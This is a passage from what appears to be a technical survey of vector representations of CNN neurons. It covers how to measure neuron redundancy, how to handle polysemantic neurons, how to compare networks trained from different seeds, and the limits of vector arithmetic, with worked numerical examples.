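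A stricter baseline for response vectors is to shuffle the order of the images separately for each neuron and find the nearest neighbours again. After shuffling, neurons respond to the same images only by chance, so the real neighbours should be clearly closer than the shuffled ones. If the vectors keep every position, the shuffle has to move each image's activation map as a whole. Adjacent cells tend to have similar values, so shuffling single cells would make chance similarities look rarer than they are.

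A threshold found this way is valid only for the space that produced it. A different encoder, layer, probe dataset or set of concepts changes the distribution of similarities, so a cut-off of 0.8 from one paper can't be assumed to work for another paper's vectors.

### From pairs to groups

The simplest way to use the similarities is to list each neuron's nearest neighbours. By cosine, A and B are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are C and D. As with a text search, there is always a top result, even when nothing matches closely, so the list should include the similarities as well as the names.

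Clustering divides the whole layer into groups, but the result depends on how the method treats indirect connections. If it joins any two neurons with a cosine above 0.6, A is connected to D and D to C, so all four neurons end up in one group even though A and C have a cosine of 0.08. A method that requires a high average similarity between groups before merging them would keep A and B apart from C and D, since the average cosine between the two pairs is only 0.34. This is usually the better result, but it puts D in the wheel group and loses its connection to dogs.

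To summarise how much a layer repeats itself, Dreyer and colleagues take each neuron's similarity to its closest other neuron and average over the layer's $m$ neurons:

$$I_{\text{red}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max_{j\neq k}\cos(\boldsymbol{\vartheta}_k,\boldsymbol{\vartheta}_j)$$

They call this redundancy. For A to D it is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.80 + 0.80)/4 = 0.90, while the average similarity over all six pairs is only 0.53. In larger layers the two numbers can be almost unrelated. If a layer has 500 neurons in 50 groups of ten identical neurons, with no similarity between groups, its redundancy is 1 but its average similarity is only 0.02.

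Sadeghi calculated the average Pearson correlation between all pairs of neurons in each convolutional layer of VGG-16, representing each neuron by counts of the classes among its 100 top images. The average fell with depth, and Sadeghi takes this as further evidence that neurons in the later layers are more specialised. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean that later layers contain fewer duplicates, because an average over all pairs mostly reflects neurons that have little to do with each other. It can fall just because the layer detects a greater variety of things.

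Sadeghi also found that the average Euclidean distance tended to rise with depth. Some of this rise would occur even if the relations between neurons stayed the same, because the distance depends on how specialised the neurons are as well as on how dissimilar they are. Each row of counts adds up to 100, so a neuron whose top images all come from one class has a vector of length 100, while a neuron with one image from each of 100 classes has a vector of length 10. If two neurons have no class in common, they are 141 apart when both are of the first kind but only 14 apart when both are of the second.

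Dreyer and colleagues found more redundancy in larger and wider networks such as ResNet101. They suggest that extra neurons leave room for duplicates, which may make the network more robust. Width also raises the redundancy score by chance, because each neuron has more candidates for its closest match: 511 in the last layer of ResNet18 and 2,047 in the last layer of ResNet101. If the similarities of unrelated neurons varied randomly around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the closest match would have an average similarity of about 0.80 in ResNet18 and 0.84 in ResNet101. Scoring random samples of 512 neurons from the wider layer would make the comparison fairer.

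Their experiments with training settings avoid this problem because the width stays the same. Drop-out, which sets random activations to zero during training, made a VGG-13's neurons more redundant but also clearer. This fits the robustness explanation, since a network that regularly loses neurons benefits from spares. Drop-out had little effect on ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. Penalising large activations during training reduced redundancy and made the neurons easier to interpret.

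### Groups for neurons with several meanings

A method that puts each neuron in exactly one group has no good place for neuron D. *NeurFlow* (2025) solves this by clustering the meanings of neurons instead of the neurons themselves:

1. Take the images that the network assigns to one class, and cut them into patches of several sizes.
2. Pick a target neuron and find the neurons in the preceding layer that influence it most, 16 by default. For each of these, collect the 50 patches that activate it most.
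3. Describe every patch by the average activation of each neuron in the layer.
4. Cluster the patches of each neuron into "semantic groups". A standard score that compares distances within and between clusters determines how many groups a neuron gets.
5. Average the patch vectors in each semantic group, then cluster these averages across all the neurons.
6. Put two neurons in the same group if they each have a semantic group in the same cluster.

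Neuron D would belong to two semantic groups, a dog group with neurons A and B and a wheel group with neuron C. A and C would not share a group.

Such groups can also resolve a single neuron's ambiguity. If D is active, the image might contain a dog or a wheel, but if A and B are active too, it's probably a dog. NeurFlow scores a group's joint activation by dividing each neuron's activation by its maximum and taking the geometric mean. Three neurons at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.60 but a geometric mean of 0.20, so one nearly inactive neuron makes the score low.

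NeurFlow's main experiments test which neurons it selects. Switching off the selected neurons reduced a network's accuracy far more than switching off the same number of random ones. In one layer of GoogLeNet, switching off the selected neurons reduced accuracy almost to zero, while switching off random ones hardly changed it. This shows that the selected neurons are important, but it doesn't show that NeurFlow groups them correctly.

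A case study of the class "bee" in a ResNet50 gives better evidence for the groups. NeurFlow found separate groups for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. Most of the images that the network wrongly classified as bees scored high on petals and green backgrounds. When the researchers switched off the neurons in these groups, the network no longer predicted "bee", whereas switching off random neurons had almost no effect. The images whose "bee" score fell most also showed the feature linked to the neurons that were switched off. These results are convincing for the groups they tested.

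The groups apply only to the class whose images supplied the patches. If that class is a breed of dog and the photographs contain no wheels, D will appear to respond only to dogs. Finding the group of wheel neurons would require repeating the analysis with a class such as "sports car". The patch vectors also come from the network under study, so they reflect its confusions.

### Similar meaning, different function

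Neurons with similar vectors may play different roles in the network. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of stripes on a zebra and stripes on a boarfish. Neurons for the two are semantically similar because an encoder will detect stripes in both sets of images. But a network that has to distinguish zebras from boarfish may use one neuron as evidence for the zebra and the other for the boarfish. Removing either as a duplicate would take away information the network needs.

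Two neurons with identical IoU rows may not be interchangeable. IoU is computed from pixel counts summed over the whole dataset, so one neuron could respond to dogs in close-up and another to dogs in the distance, and their rows could still have a cosine similarity of 1.00. Finding functional duplicates requires comparing the neurons' activations on the same images.

A functional duplicate still can't simply be deleted. Suppose neuron 2's activation is always half that of neuron 1, and the next layer multiplies them by the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. With $a$ for the activation of neuron 1, their joint contribution is

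$$w_1 a + w_2\,\frac{a}{2}=\Bigl(w_1+\frac{w_2}{2}\Bigr)a$$

Deleting neuron 2 on its own loses the second term, but the output stays exactly the same if we also add half of neuron 2's outgoing weight to that of neuron 1. This is called merging, which *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) presents as an alternative to simple pruning for neurons with similar input-output behaviour.

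*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) merges two neurons if their activations have a high Pearson correlation (the cosine after subtracting each neuron's average) and their activation profiles differ on only a small percentage of the samples. The second condition helps because a few very strong responses can produce a high correlation between neurons that behave differently on most images. After the merge, the remaining neuron takes over the contributions of both.

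Another approach is to delete a neuron and let further training compensate for the loss. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) pairs each neuron with the one whose feature maps are most similar, then removes one neuron at random from each pair whose similarity is above a threshold. It trains the remaining network further before the next round. A mistaken match does less harm here because the other neurons can adjust.

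Semantic vectors are useful for listing possible duplicate neurons, for example when a layer has too many neurons to inspect. The decision to remove a neuron should depend on its activations and on how the network's output changes without it. The test images should include damaged or unusual ones, since spare neurons may matter only when others fail.

### Comparing layers and networks

Vectors for neurons in the same layer can be compared directly, because each entry in one vector corresponds to the same entry in the others. Comparing vectors across layers or networks requires another way to match their entries.

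Comparing neurons across networks requires vectors in the same space. IoU rows, response vectors with one number per image, and encoder vectors meet this requirement if you use the same concepts, images or encoder for every network. Learned vectors need a shared space like ConceptEvo's. Concept vectors have one number per neuron, so they can't be compared across networks, because neuron 5 in one network has nothing to do with neuron 5 in another.

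*Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) avoids this last problem by comparing how concept vectors respond to the same test images. One method turns each concept's response to an image into a mask, enlarges all masks to the same size, and averages the IoU of two concepts' masks over the images. The other calculates the cosine between a concept vector and its layer's activations for each image. The Pearson correlation between two layers' series of cosines then shows whether they vary similarly across the images for that concept. Both methods would also work for single neurons, with activation maps replacing the concept masks in the first and activations replacing the cosines in the second.

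The three object detectors examined with these methods, YOLOv5s, SSD and Faster R-CNN, had learned similar concepts at about the same relative depth, despite having different architectures and numbers of layers. However, one of the two datasets consists of celebrity portraits, in which faces occupy roughly the same place, and this makes it easier for masks to overlap.

To compare whole sets of neurons, Dreyer and colleagues find the closest match in network N for each neuron in network M, then average the similarities. The score depends on the direction of the comparison. If M contains neurons A and B while N contains A and C, the score from M to N is 1.00 because both of M's neurons have a perfect match, but the score from N to M is only 0.54 because C has no perfect match in M. Reporting both scores shows which network has something the other lacks.

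### Do networks trained separately learn the same neurons?

Two networks with the same architecture and training data still differ if their weights start from different random values. *Convergent Learning* (2015) found that some features appear reliably in several networks but others don't. Groups of neurons spanned similar spaces in different networks, but the individual neurons within them differed.

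Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They trained VGG and ResNet networks from different seeds and looked for matches between groups of neurons in the same layer. Two groups match if weighted sums of the activations in each group can reproduce the activations of every neuron in the other, with an error of at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the length of that neuron's activation vector. In most convolutional layers, very few neurons belonged to any match, and in deep networks the share was almost zero. More neurons matched in layers near the input and output, but even there hardly any single neurons or small groups did.

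This test is strict. For two single neurons to match, the cosine of their activations must be at least $\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}$, which is 0.87 even for a generous $\epsilon$ of 0.5. One failure can also cause others, because the algorithm drops any neuron it can't reproduce, which leaves fewer neurons for reproducing those in the other network. Two layers could share much of their information and still have no match. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the networks learn different things or the measure is poor.

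Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, says the measure is at fault and gives an example of two tiny networks with identical outputs but no match in the hidden layer. The example doesn't work as printed, because with the given weights and inputs the two networks have different outputs, and the first hidden neuron has the same activations in both, which is an exact match. Johnson also argues that the two hidden layers are equivalent because their activations span isomorphic spaces, but any two spaces with the same number of dimensions are isomorphic, whatever the neurons detect.

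The main point is still correct, as a small example shows. On three images, one network's two hidden neurons have activations (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the other network's have (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). If each network's output is its first neuron minus its second, both produce (1, −1, 0). The second network's neurons also respond to the third image. These responses cancel in the output, but they prevent any weighted sum of one network's neurons from reproducing either neuron of the other.

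Newer work suggests that many neurons fail to match because networks combine the same features differently. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) calculates how much this lowers measured similarity. If a neuron in one network detects a single feature, and its best counterpart in the other mixes that feature equally with others, for $n$ unrelated features in total, their correlation is $1/\sqrt{n}$. When $n = 3$, the correlation is 0.58, even though both networks represent the feature that the first neuron detects.

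Longon and colleagues then trained pairs of ResNet50s from different seeds and compared them on 50,000 images, using a method that finds the best overall pairing of neurons. They repeated the comparison with units from sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate mixed features. These units matched better than the original neurons in a deep layer but worse in an intermediate layer. The researchers think the intermediate neurons may already be fairly unmixed, so the autoencoder's errors outweigh its benefits. They also acknowledge that an autoencoder might create new features instead of recovering the network's own. The deep-layer result therefore supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

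Other recent reviews also report more similarity than the 2018 study. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), large comparisons of vision networks have found one-to-one and soft matches between neurons well above chance, with early layers matching early layers and late layers late ones. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes a 2021 finding that a single affine layer, which replaces each neuron with a weighted sum of all neurons plus a constant, can closely align the inner layers of two convolutional networks trained from different seeds. Unlike a one-to-one comparison, such a layer can undo differences in how the networks mix their features.

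A low similarity between single neurons of two networks is therefore weak evidence that the networks have learned different things. A comparison of two architectures should also include a comparison of two networks with the same architecture, trained from different seeds. If a VGG matches a ResNet as well as one ResNet matches another, the comparison shows no effect of architecture.

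## Adding vectors and handling neurons with several meanings

Word2vec became famous partly for its vector arithmetic. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word, excluding those three, is "queen". If neuron vectors worked the same way, the vector of a neuron that responds to both dogs and wheels would be close to the sum of the vectors of a dog neuron and a wheel neuron. We could then explain polysemantic neurons in terms of simpler ones.

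### Finding a mixed neuron by addition

Han and colleagues added pairs of the 16-number vectors they had learned for neurons in a ResNet-18, then calculated the cosine similarity between each sum and the original vectors. Their illustrations show polysemantic neurons, each next to simpler neurons whose responses complement each other. They chose which images to show and don't report how often the method works or how close the matches are.

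Neurons A (dogs and cats), C (wheels) and D (dogs and wheels) from the table of IoU scores give a similar result. The sum of A and C is (0.13, 0.08, 0.14, 0.04), and its cosine with D is 0.96, compared with 0.61 for A alone and 0.80 for C alone. D therefore looks like a mixture of A and C.

However, the sum adds nothing to what the pairwise similarities already contain. If the vectors $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ all have length 1, then

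$$\cos(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{c},\,\mathbf{d})=\frac{\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{d})+\cos(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{d})}{\sqrt{2+2\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{c})}}$$

With 0.61, 0.80 and 0.08 (the cosine of A and C), this gives 0.96 again. The result is high whenever D resembles both neurons and the two neurons don't resemble each other.

A higher cosine for the sum than for either vector alone is therefore weak evidence. If A and C are unrelated and each has a cosine of 0.6 with D, their sum has a cosine of 0.85 with D. Even a component shared by all vectors causes an increase. If every pair of neurons in a layer has a cosine of 0.75 just because all the vectors describe photographs, the sum of any two neurons' vectors has a cosine of 0.80 with any third.

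The lengths of Han and colleagues' vectors have no meaning, but they affect the sum. If one of two unrelated vectors is three times as long as the other, the sum has a cosine of 0.95 with the longer one and 0.32 with the shorter one. Scaling every vector to length 1 before adding solves this, though Han and colleagues don't mention doing it. The search also has to leave out the two neurons in the sum, because the sum of two unrelated vectors of equal length has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them, and often no third neuron is closer.

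### How good a match chance produces

A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs, and with that many sums to choose from, some will be close to a given neuron by luck. For random directions in $n$ dimensions, the probability that a cosine exceeds $t$ is

$$P(\cos>t)=\frac{\int_t^1(1-u^2)^{(n-3)/2}\,du}{\int_{-1}^1(1-u^2)^{(n-3)/2}\,du}$$

With $n = 16$ and $t = 0.85$, this is about 0.0000078, or one in 128,000. There are 130,305 pairs that don't contain the target neuron, so on average about one of them will have a cosine above 0.85 with the target by chance. The sums aren't independent, because each neuron occurs in many pairs. This makes the chance matches cluster but doesn't change their average number.

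The baseline depends on what the search is allowed to vary. The table shows the cosine that one candidate should exceed on average if all 512 vectors are random:

| Search | Candidates | Cosine in 16 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pair, nearest other neuron | 510 | 0.66 |
| Fixed target neuron, best pair | 130,305 | 0.85 |
| Any pair with any target | about 67 million | 0.94 |

Someone who wants a few good illustrations can pick them from the last row. A layer of random vectors would contain about 500 combinations with a cosine above 0.85, and some would probably look sensible.

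The chance level is high even compared with the score of a true mixture. Suppose D's activation map is identical to A's on half of the images and to C's on the other half, while the maps of A and C never overlap. The loss used by Han and colleagues sets a target cosine of about 0.62 between D and each of A and C, so the sum of A's and C's vectors would have a cosine of 2 × 0.62/√2 = 0.88 with D. A random layer would contain about 100 combinations at least that good. With 16 dimensions and these targets, the cosine alone can hardly distinguish a perfect mixture from a coincidence.

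Real semantic vectors are not random, so these numbers are only a guide. A baseline for a given layer could use random target vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones, and record the best sum for each. One could also test the pair without using the vectors, by merging the activation masks of A and C and measuring the overlap with D's mask on images not used to choose the pair. If D responds to what A and C respond to, the overlap should be much larger than for randomly chosen pairs.

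### Which vectors can be added

Whether addition makes sense also depends on how the vectors were built. Rows of IoU scores, for example, don't add. Suppose a perfect dog neuron scores (1, 0) for "dog" and "wheel", and a perfect wheel neuron scores (0, 1). A third neuron responds to both, and its mask in the probe images covers exactly a dog of 100 pixels and a wheel of 10 pixels. The mask has 110 pixels, so the neuron's IoU is 100/110 = 0.91 for "dog" and 10/110 = 0.09 for "wheel". The sum (1, 1) has a cosine of only 0.77 with the third neuron's row, while the dog neuron alone has 0.995. A search by addition would therefore match the third neuron to the dog neuron and leave out the wheel neuron, because adding it lowers the cosine.

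Recall, the share of a concept's pixels that a mask covers, does better. The third neuron has a recall of 1 for both concepts, so its row is exactly the sum of the other two. Recall adds up this way whenever the two masks don't overlap. In practice, Network Dissection gives every neuron the same amount of active area, so a mixed neuron divides its area between its meanings. This doesn't change the cosine as long as all the entries shrink in the same proportion.

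Vectors that record activations at every position also add correctly if the mixed neuron's activation equals the sum of the other two neurons' activations everywhere. Vectors that record one maximum per image may not add correctly for images that show both things. If a dog and a wheel in different places each cause an activation of 4, the mixed neuron's maximum is 4, but the other two neurons' maxima add up to 8.

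In SemanticLens, if half of a neuron's crops show dogs and half show wheels, the average of the crops' vectors points in roughly the same direction as the sum of a dog neuron's vector and a wheel neuron's vector. If 27 crops show dogs and 3 show wheels, the average is almost the same as the dog neuron's vector. Searching with the sum therefore finds only neurons whose strongest responses are divided fairly evenly between the two concepts.

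### Formulas with "and", "or" and "not"

Even where addition works, it describes only one relation between two meanings. A neuron that responds to dogs and to cars separately should have a vector near "dog + car", but so might a neuron that responds only to dogs sitting in cars. Subtraction is no better at expressing exclusion, because an IoU row can't contain negative scores. A neuron suppressed by a colour therefore gets the same score of 0 for that colour as a neuron that ignores it.

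The logical formulas of Mu and Andreas can express all of these relations. For the neuron that covers a 100-pixel dog and a 10-pixel wheel, the formula "dog OR wheel" has an IoU of 1.00, compared with 0.91 for "dog" alone. Their method builds the formulas step by step:

1. Calculate the neuron's IoU with every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of these with another concept, using AND, OR or NOT, and calculate the IoU of every new formula.
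3. Keep the ten best formulas and repeat until they reach the maximum length.

For the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes, allowing formulas of up to ten concepts instead of one raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. Longer formulas added little.

Of the 128 neurons that Mu and Andreas inspected by hand, 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. For 50 of them, the words in the formula were clearly related, such as different kinds of tower. Another 28 responded to a shared visual feature that isn't apparent from the words, as with the vertical-rails neuron. The other ten responded to something narrower than any single label, for example "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". So a formula with several ORs is not evidence that a neuron is polysemantic. Someone has to look at the images to decide whether the concepts have something in common.

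The rise in IoU from 0.059 to 0.099 also needs a chance baseline. With about 1,100 concepts and three ways to attach each one to ten existing formulas, every step tries around 33,000 candidates and keeps the best. The IoU would rise somewhat even for a neuron with scattered responses, because some concept will always happen to cover a few more of its active pixels. Scoring the finished formulas on images not used in the search would show how much of the rise is real.

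A formula also gives every concept in it equal weight, although a neuron may respond strongly to dogs and weakly to wheels. A weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 1 × wheel" preserves this difference and is a vector, so it can be compared with the weighted sums for other neurons. But it can't express "dogs only when they are in cars" unless the list of concepts includes that combination. Weighted sums are therefore useful for comparing neurons, and formulas for explaining a single neuron that the weights describe badly.

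### Concepts as mixtures of neurons

So far, the mixtures describe one neuron in terms of several concepts. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) did the opposite with Net2Vec and described one concept in terms of several neurons. They marked where each neuron of a layer was among its top 0.5% of activations, then learned one weight per neuron so that the weighted sum of these marks predicted the outline of the concept:

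$$M(x)=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[A_k(x)>T_k]\Bigr)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $A_k(x)$ is the activation of neuron $k$ at one position in image $x$, and $T_k$ is the neuron's threshold. The term with $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the activation exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The position counts as part of the concept if the result is above one half. The weights $w_k$ form the concept vector. A second version learns to predict whether the concept occurs anywhere in the image.

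On images not used for training, the mixtures usually beat the best single neuron. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, they matched or beat it at outlining 76% of concepts and at recognising 88%. Most of the failures involved very small objects or concepts with few training images. Outlining performance peaked with 8 neurons for materials and object parts, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours.

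These results show that a single neuron rarely contains all that a layer encodes about a concept. The neuron-by-concept table is still useful because each column of IoU scores is a rough version of a learned concept vector. In the same layer, the learned weights (with negative ones set to zero) correlated significantly with the single neurons' IoU scores for 82% of the concepts.

A single neuron can also help represent several concepts. In *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*, Fong and Vedaldi list 13 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, each with an IoU above 0.15 for at least two concepts. Few of these look truly polysemantic. One matches "polka-dotted", "honeycombed", "chequered" and three similar textures, so it probably detects any repeating pattern of small shapes. Another matches swimming pools, aquariums and pool tables, which often have large blue or green surfaces.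 High scores for several concepts are therefore not enough to show that a neuron has several meanings, and the images should be checked as well.

### Arithmetic with concept vectors

Fong and Vedaldi also added and subtracted concept vectors. "Grass + blue − green" was closest to "sky", with a cosine of 0.17. "Tree − wood" was closest to "plant" (0.36) and "flower" (0.29), and "grass − green" to "earth" (0.22) and "path" (0.21). "Person − torso" was closest to "foot" (0.12) and "hand" (0.10), but "grass" was third with 0.09.

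These cosines are low. The vectors have 256 numbers, and the best of about 680 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.18 with the result, slightly higher than "sky". The inputs must also have been left out of the ranking, because if "grass", "blue" and "green" were unrelated, "grass" would have a cosine of 0.58 with the result and rank first. But "sky" is the answer one would hope for, and it stands out from the other concepts, since the runner-up has only 0.10. The four examples make it plausible that some concept vectors support arithmetic, but without a success rate they don't show how often it works.

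They provide even less support for arithmetic with neuron vectors. A concept vector is a set of weights for combining neurons. Adding the vectors for dogs and wheels gives a combined detector whose output before the sigmoid is the sum of the two original pre-sigmoid outputs, so the addition can be tested on images. A neuron's semantic vector only describes the neuron, and nothing in the network applies it to an image. Even if the sum of two columns in the neuron-by-concept table resembles a third column, the sum of two rows may not resemble a third row.

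Results from one kind of concept vector don't necessarily carry over to another, even for the same layer. The concepts closest to "dog" were "cat" and "horse" when Fong and Vedaldi trained the weights to outline objects, but "muzzle" and "paw" when they trained the weights to recognise images. Anyone who uses vector arithmetic has to test it again for each way of building the vectors.

### What an average hides

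SemanticLens averages the vectors of a neuron's top crops, which works well if the crops all show the same thing. If they show two unrelated things, the average lies between their vectors and may be close to neurons that share neither meaning.

*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* describes a neuron in the network InceptionV3 that responds to apples and to sports scenes. Suppose an encoder maps half of the neuron's crops to an apple direction and half to a sports direction at right angles to it. The average of these vectors has a cosine of 0.71 with both a pure apple neuron and a pure sports neuron. Suppose the layer also has a neuron for tennis balls, which are round like apples and appear in sports photographs, and its vector has a cosine of 0.6 with each direction. Its cosine with the average is 0.85, so the tennis-ball neuron becomes the nearest neighbour of a neuron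 that may never respond to tennis balls.

The same thing can happen with text search. The query "tennis ball" would rank this neuron above many neurons that do respond to round objects. IoU rows are safer here because they keep dogs and wheels in separate columns.

### Measuring how mixed a neuron is

Dreyer and colleagues calculate a polysemanticity score to find such neurons. They divide a neuron's crops into two groups with a standard clustering method, add up the encoder's vectors within each group, and subtract the cosine of the two sums from 1:

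$$I_{\text{poly}}=1-\cos\Bigl(\sum_{\mathbf{v}\in V_1}\mathbf{v},\;\sum_{\mathbf{v}\in V_2}\mathbf{v}\Bigr)$$

Here $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the two groups of crop vectors. The score is close to 0 if both groups show the same thing and 1 if they are unrelated.

To compare the score with human judgement, Dreyer and colleagues showed people a neuron's 20 top crops and asked how many themes they saw. "One" counted as 0, "two" or "three or more" as 1, and "no common theme" as 0.5. A control question showed either the crops of one clear neuron or a mixture from two, so the researchers could discard results from inattentive participants. The score agreed with people's answers better than either clarity or the increase in clarity after clustering did.

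*PURE* (2024) uses a measure like this last one. It divides each neuron's top images into two clusters and measures how much more similar the images are within a cluster than across the whole set. This gain in similarity was larger for a few hundred of a layer's 2,048 neurons than for the rest, which suggests that these neurons are more polysemantic. One neuron with three apparent meanings showed little gain, because two clusters can't separate three meanings. The score of Dreyer and colleagues should work better for such a neuron, since a cluster with two of the meanings would still differ from a cluster with the third. But it can't show how many meanings a neuron has.

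The score also ignores the size of the groups. If the clustering puts 29 pictures of dogs in one group and a single picture of a bridge in the other, the score is as high as for 15 dogs and 15 bridges. Storing the group sizes with the score would reveal the imbalance. Because the method always makes two groups, even a neuron with one meaning gets a score slightly above 0.

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) deals with this by comparing its scores with those of randomised data. Its index is the product of three separately calibrated parts. They measure whether a neuron's top patches form separate clusters in CLIP's space, whether these clusters correspond to different class labels, and whether they correspond to different descriptions in words. A high value therefore requires all three kinds of evidence, which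 should prevent many false alarms. However, the index may miss a neuron whose two meanings occur in photographs of the same class, such as a dog's face and its lead.

All of these measures depend on which images the encoder represents as similar. Another neuron from the InceptionV3 study responds to elliptical shapes on many kinds of object. If the encoder groups images by the objects in them, this neuron might get a high polysemanticity score even though it detects a single shape.

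### Giving one neuron several vectors

Once a neuron looks mixed, the simplest remedy is to give it one vector per meaning. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) finds the meanings by looking at how the whole layer responds to a neuron's top images:

1. Take the 100 images that activate the neuron most, and describe each one by the average activation of every neuron in the layer. In the layer studied, this gives 2,048 numbers per image.
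2. Merge images that are close together in this space into clusters, until the remaining clusters are further apart than a chosen limit. This determines the number of clusters.
3. Repeat the clustering with k-means, which assigns each image to the nearest cluster centre, using that number of clusters. Remove outliers and clusters with fewer than five images.
4. Average the activations in each remaining cluster and scale the result to length 1.

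For the apple-and-sports neuron, the method first found three clusters. The third consisted of three images with a net-like pattern, so step 3 removed it. The ellipse neuron had only one cluster, presumably because the whole layer responds similarly to the ellipses, whatever the object. A third neuron responded to underwater scenes. With a low limit, the method separated scuba divers from coral and other scenery, and with a higher one it merged them. The number of meanings therefore depends partly on the limit the user chooses.

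Eight people, three of them experts, tested the results for the first eight neurons in the layer. They always identified the image that didn't belong, and agreed with the suggested labels 97% of the time. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. The researchers also report that images have a much higher cosine similarity to the average of their cluster than to the original neuron's direction. That is nearly guaranteed, because the average is calculated from those images, while the neuron's direction has only one nonzero component out of 2,048.

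These are concept vectors, so the apple vector describes the whole layer's response to apples, and many neurons contribute to it. To get semantic vectors for the original neuron, a builder can keep the clusters but average the encoder's vectors for the crops in each cluster. Neuron D would then have one vector for dogs and another for wheels.

Comparing two neurons now means comparing all of their vectors, for example by taking the highest cosine of any pair. D would then be very similar to both A and C, as it should be. NeurFlow's semantic groups work in a similar way. Two neurons with three vectors each give nine pairs that could be similar by chance, so the chance baseline has to use the same number of vectors per neuron. Storing the share of crops behind each vector is also useful, because without it a meaning with five images will count as much as one with fifty.

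### Splitting the neuron itself

Giving a neuron several vectors leaves the network unchanged, whereas two recent methods replace a neuron that has several meanings with several simpler ones. Both assume that different meanings usually reach a neuron through different connections. If a neuron responds to dogs and wheels, its response to dogs should come mainly from earlier neurons that respond to ears and fur, and its response to wheels from those that respond to tyres and spokes.

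In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) look for neurons that are relevant to two classes. For each class, they calculate how much every neuron in the previous layer contributes to such a neuron on average. They call the neuron polysemantic if the cosine between the two lists of contributions is below 0.5. For example, one neuron in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, and its two lists have a cosine of 0.47. A neuron for a feature that two dog breeds share would have a higher cosine, because the same earlier neurons contribute in both cases.

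They then make two copies of the neuron and remove the connections that belong to cauliflowers from one copy and those that belong to clocks from the other. Connections that belong to neither would now count twice, so the network subtracts the output of a third copy that contains only these connections. This keeps the total the same as before. On new images of the first class, the first copy's activation averaged 114% of the original neuron's, and the second copy's averaged −9%. For the other class, the values were −21% and 125%. The separation is good but not perfect, and the method needs class labels, so it can't separate two meanings that occur within one class.

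*DUNE* (2026) splits a neuron into subunits without needing labels. At each of the image positions where the neuron is most active, it multiplies each incoming weight by the activation that weight receives, which gives one list of contributions per position. It clusters these lists with a method that determines the number of clusters automatically, and creates one subunit per cluster. It assigns each incoming weight to the subunit or subunits where its contribution is clearly larger than in the others. If no subunits meet this condition, all of them share the weight equally.

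Here is an invented example with three connections:

| Earlier neuron | Original weight | Dog subunit | Wheel subunit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Tyre | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Outline | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the ear, tyre and outline neurons have activations of 4, 0 and 2 at a position on a dog. The original neuron's weighted sum is 8 + 0 + 2 = 10. The dog subunit's sum is 8 + 1 = 9 and the wheel subunit's is 0 + 1 = 1, which also total 10. The subunits' total equals the original sum for every image because the weights in each row add up to the original weight. The network has to add the subunits' sums before it sets negative values to zero, because the reverse order could change the result.

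A builder can then compute a semantic vector for each subunit from its top images. Unlike clusters of images, subunits have activations on every image, so the builder can also switch off the wheel part of a neuron and see what changes. The method depends on the two meanings having different sources. If the previous layer has neurons that already mix dogs and wheels, the lists of contributions may look alike, in which case the method will find only one meaning.

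### Replacing neurons with learned directions

A more radical option is to use directions in a layer's activation space, rather than single neurons, as the basic unit. Each direction is a weighted mixture of the layer's neurons, and a single neuron is the mixture with one nonzero weight. Most concepts take several neurons to represent, so we have no strong reason to expect single neurons to be the cleanest directions.

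In *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks*, Gu and Tresp (2020) found that keeping a selected group of neurons and zeroing the rest raised the probability of the correct class far more than increasing the activation of one neuron. For a fully connected layer of VGG-16, they gave each ImageNet class a vector based on how often each neuron was active for that class. They call these "semantic vectors", but they are concept vectors because each has one number per neuron. For 50,000 images, they took the neuron most often active for the correct class and set it to 1.5 times the highest activation in the layer. This raised the probability of the correct class by about 0.000001 on average. When they kept the neurons with large entries in the class's vector and set the rest to zero, the probability rose by 0.19. Keeping the same number of randomly selected neurons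 had almost no effect.

The random selection is a good control, but the comparison with the single neuron isn't fair, because one change affects only that neuron while the other removes most of the layer, including evidence for competing classes. The experiment shows that information about a class is spread over many neurons, not that a single neuron has no meaning.

One argument for still analyzing single neurons is that the step that turns negative sums into zero acts on each neuron separately, which makes the network more likely to align at least some features with single neurons. Coherent top images also don't prove that a learned direction is special, because even random mixtures of a layer's neurons have top patches that look coherent, as Szegedy and colleagues found in 2014 (cited by Fong and Vedaldi).

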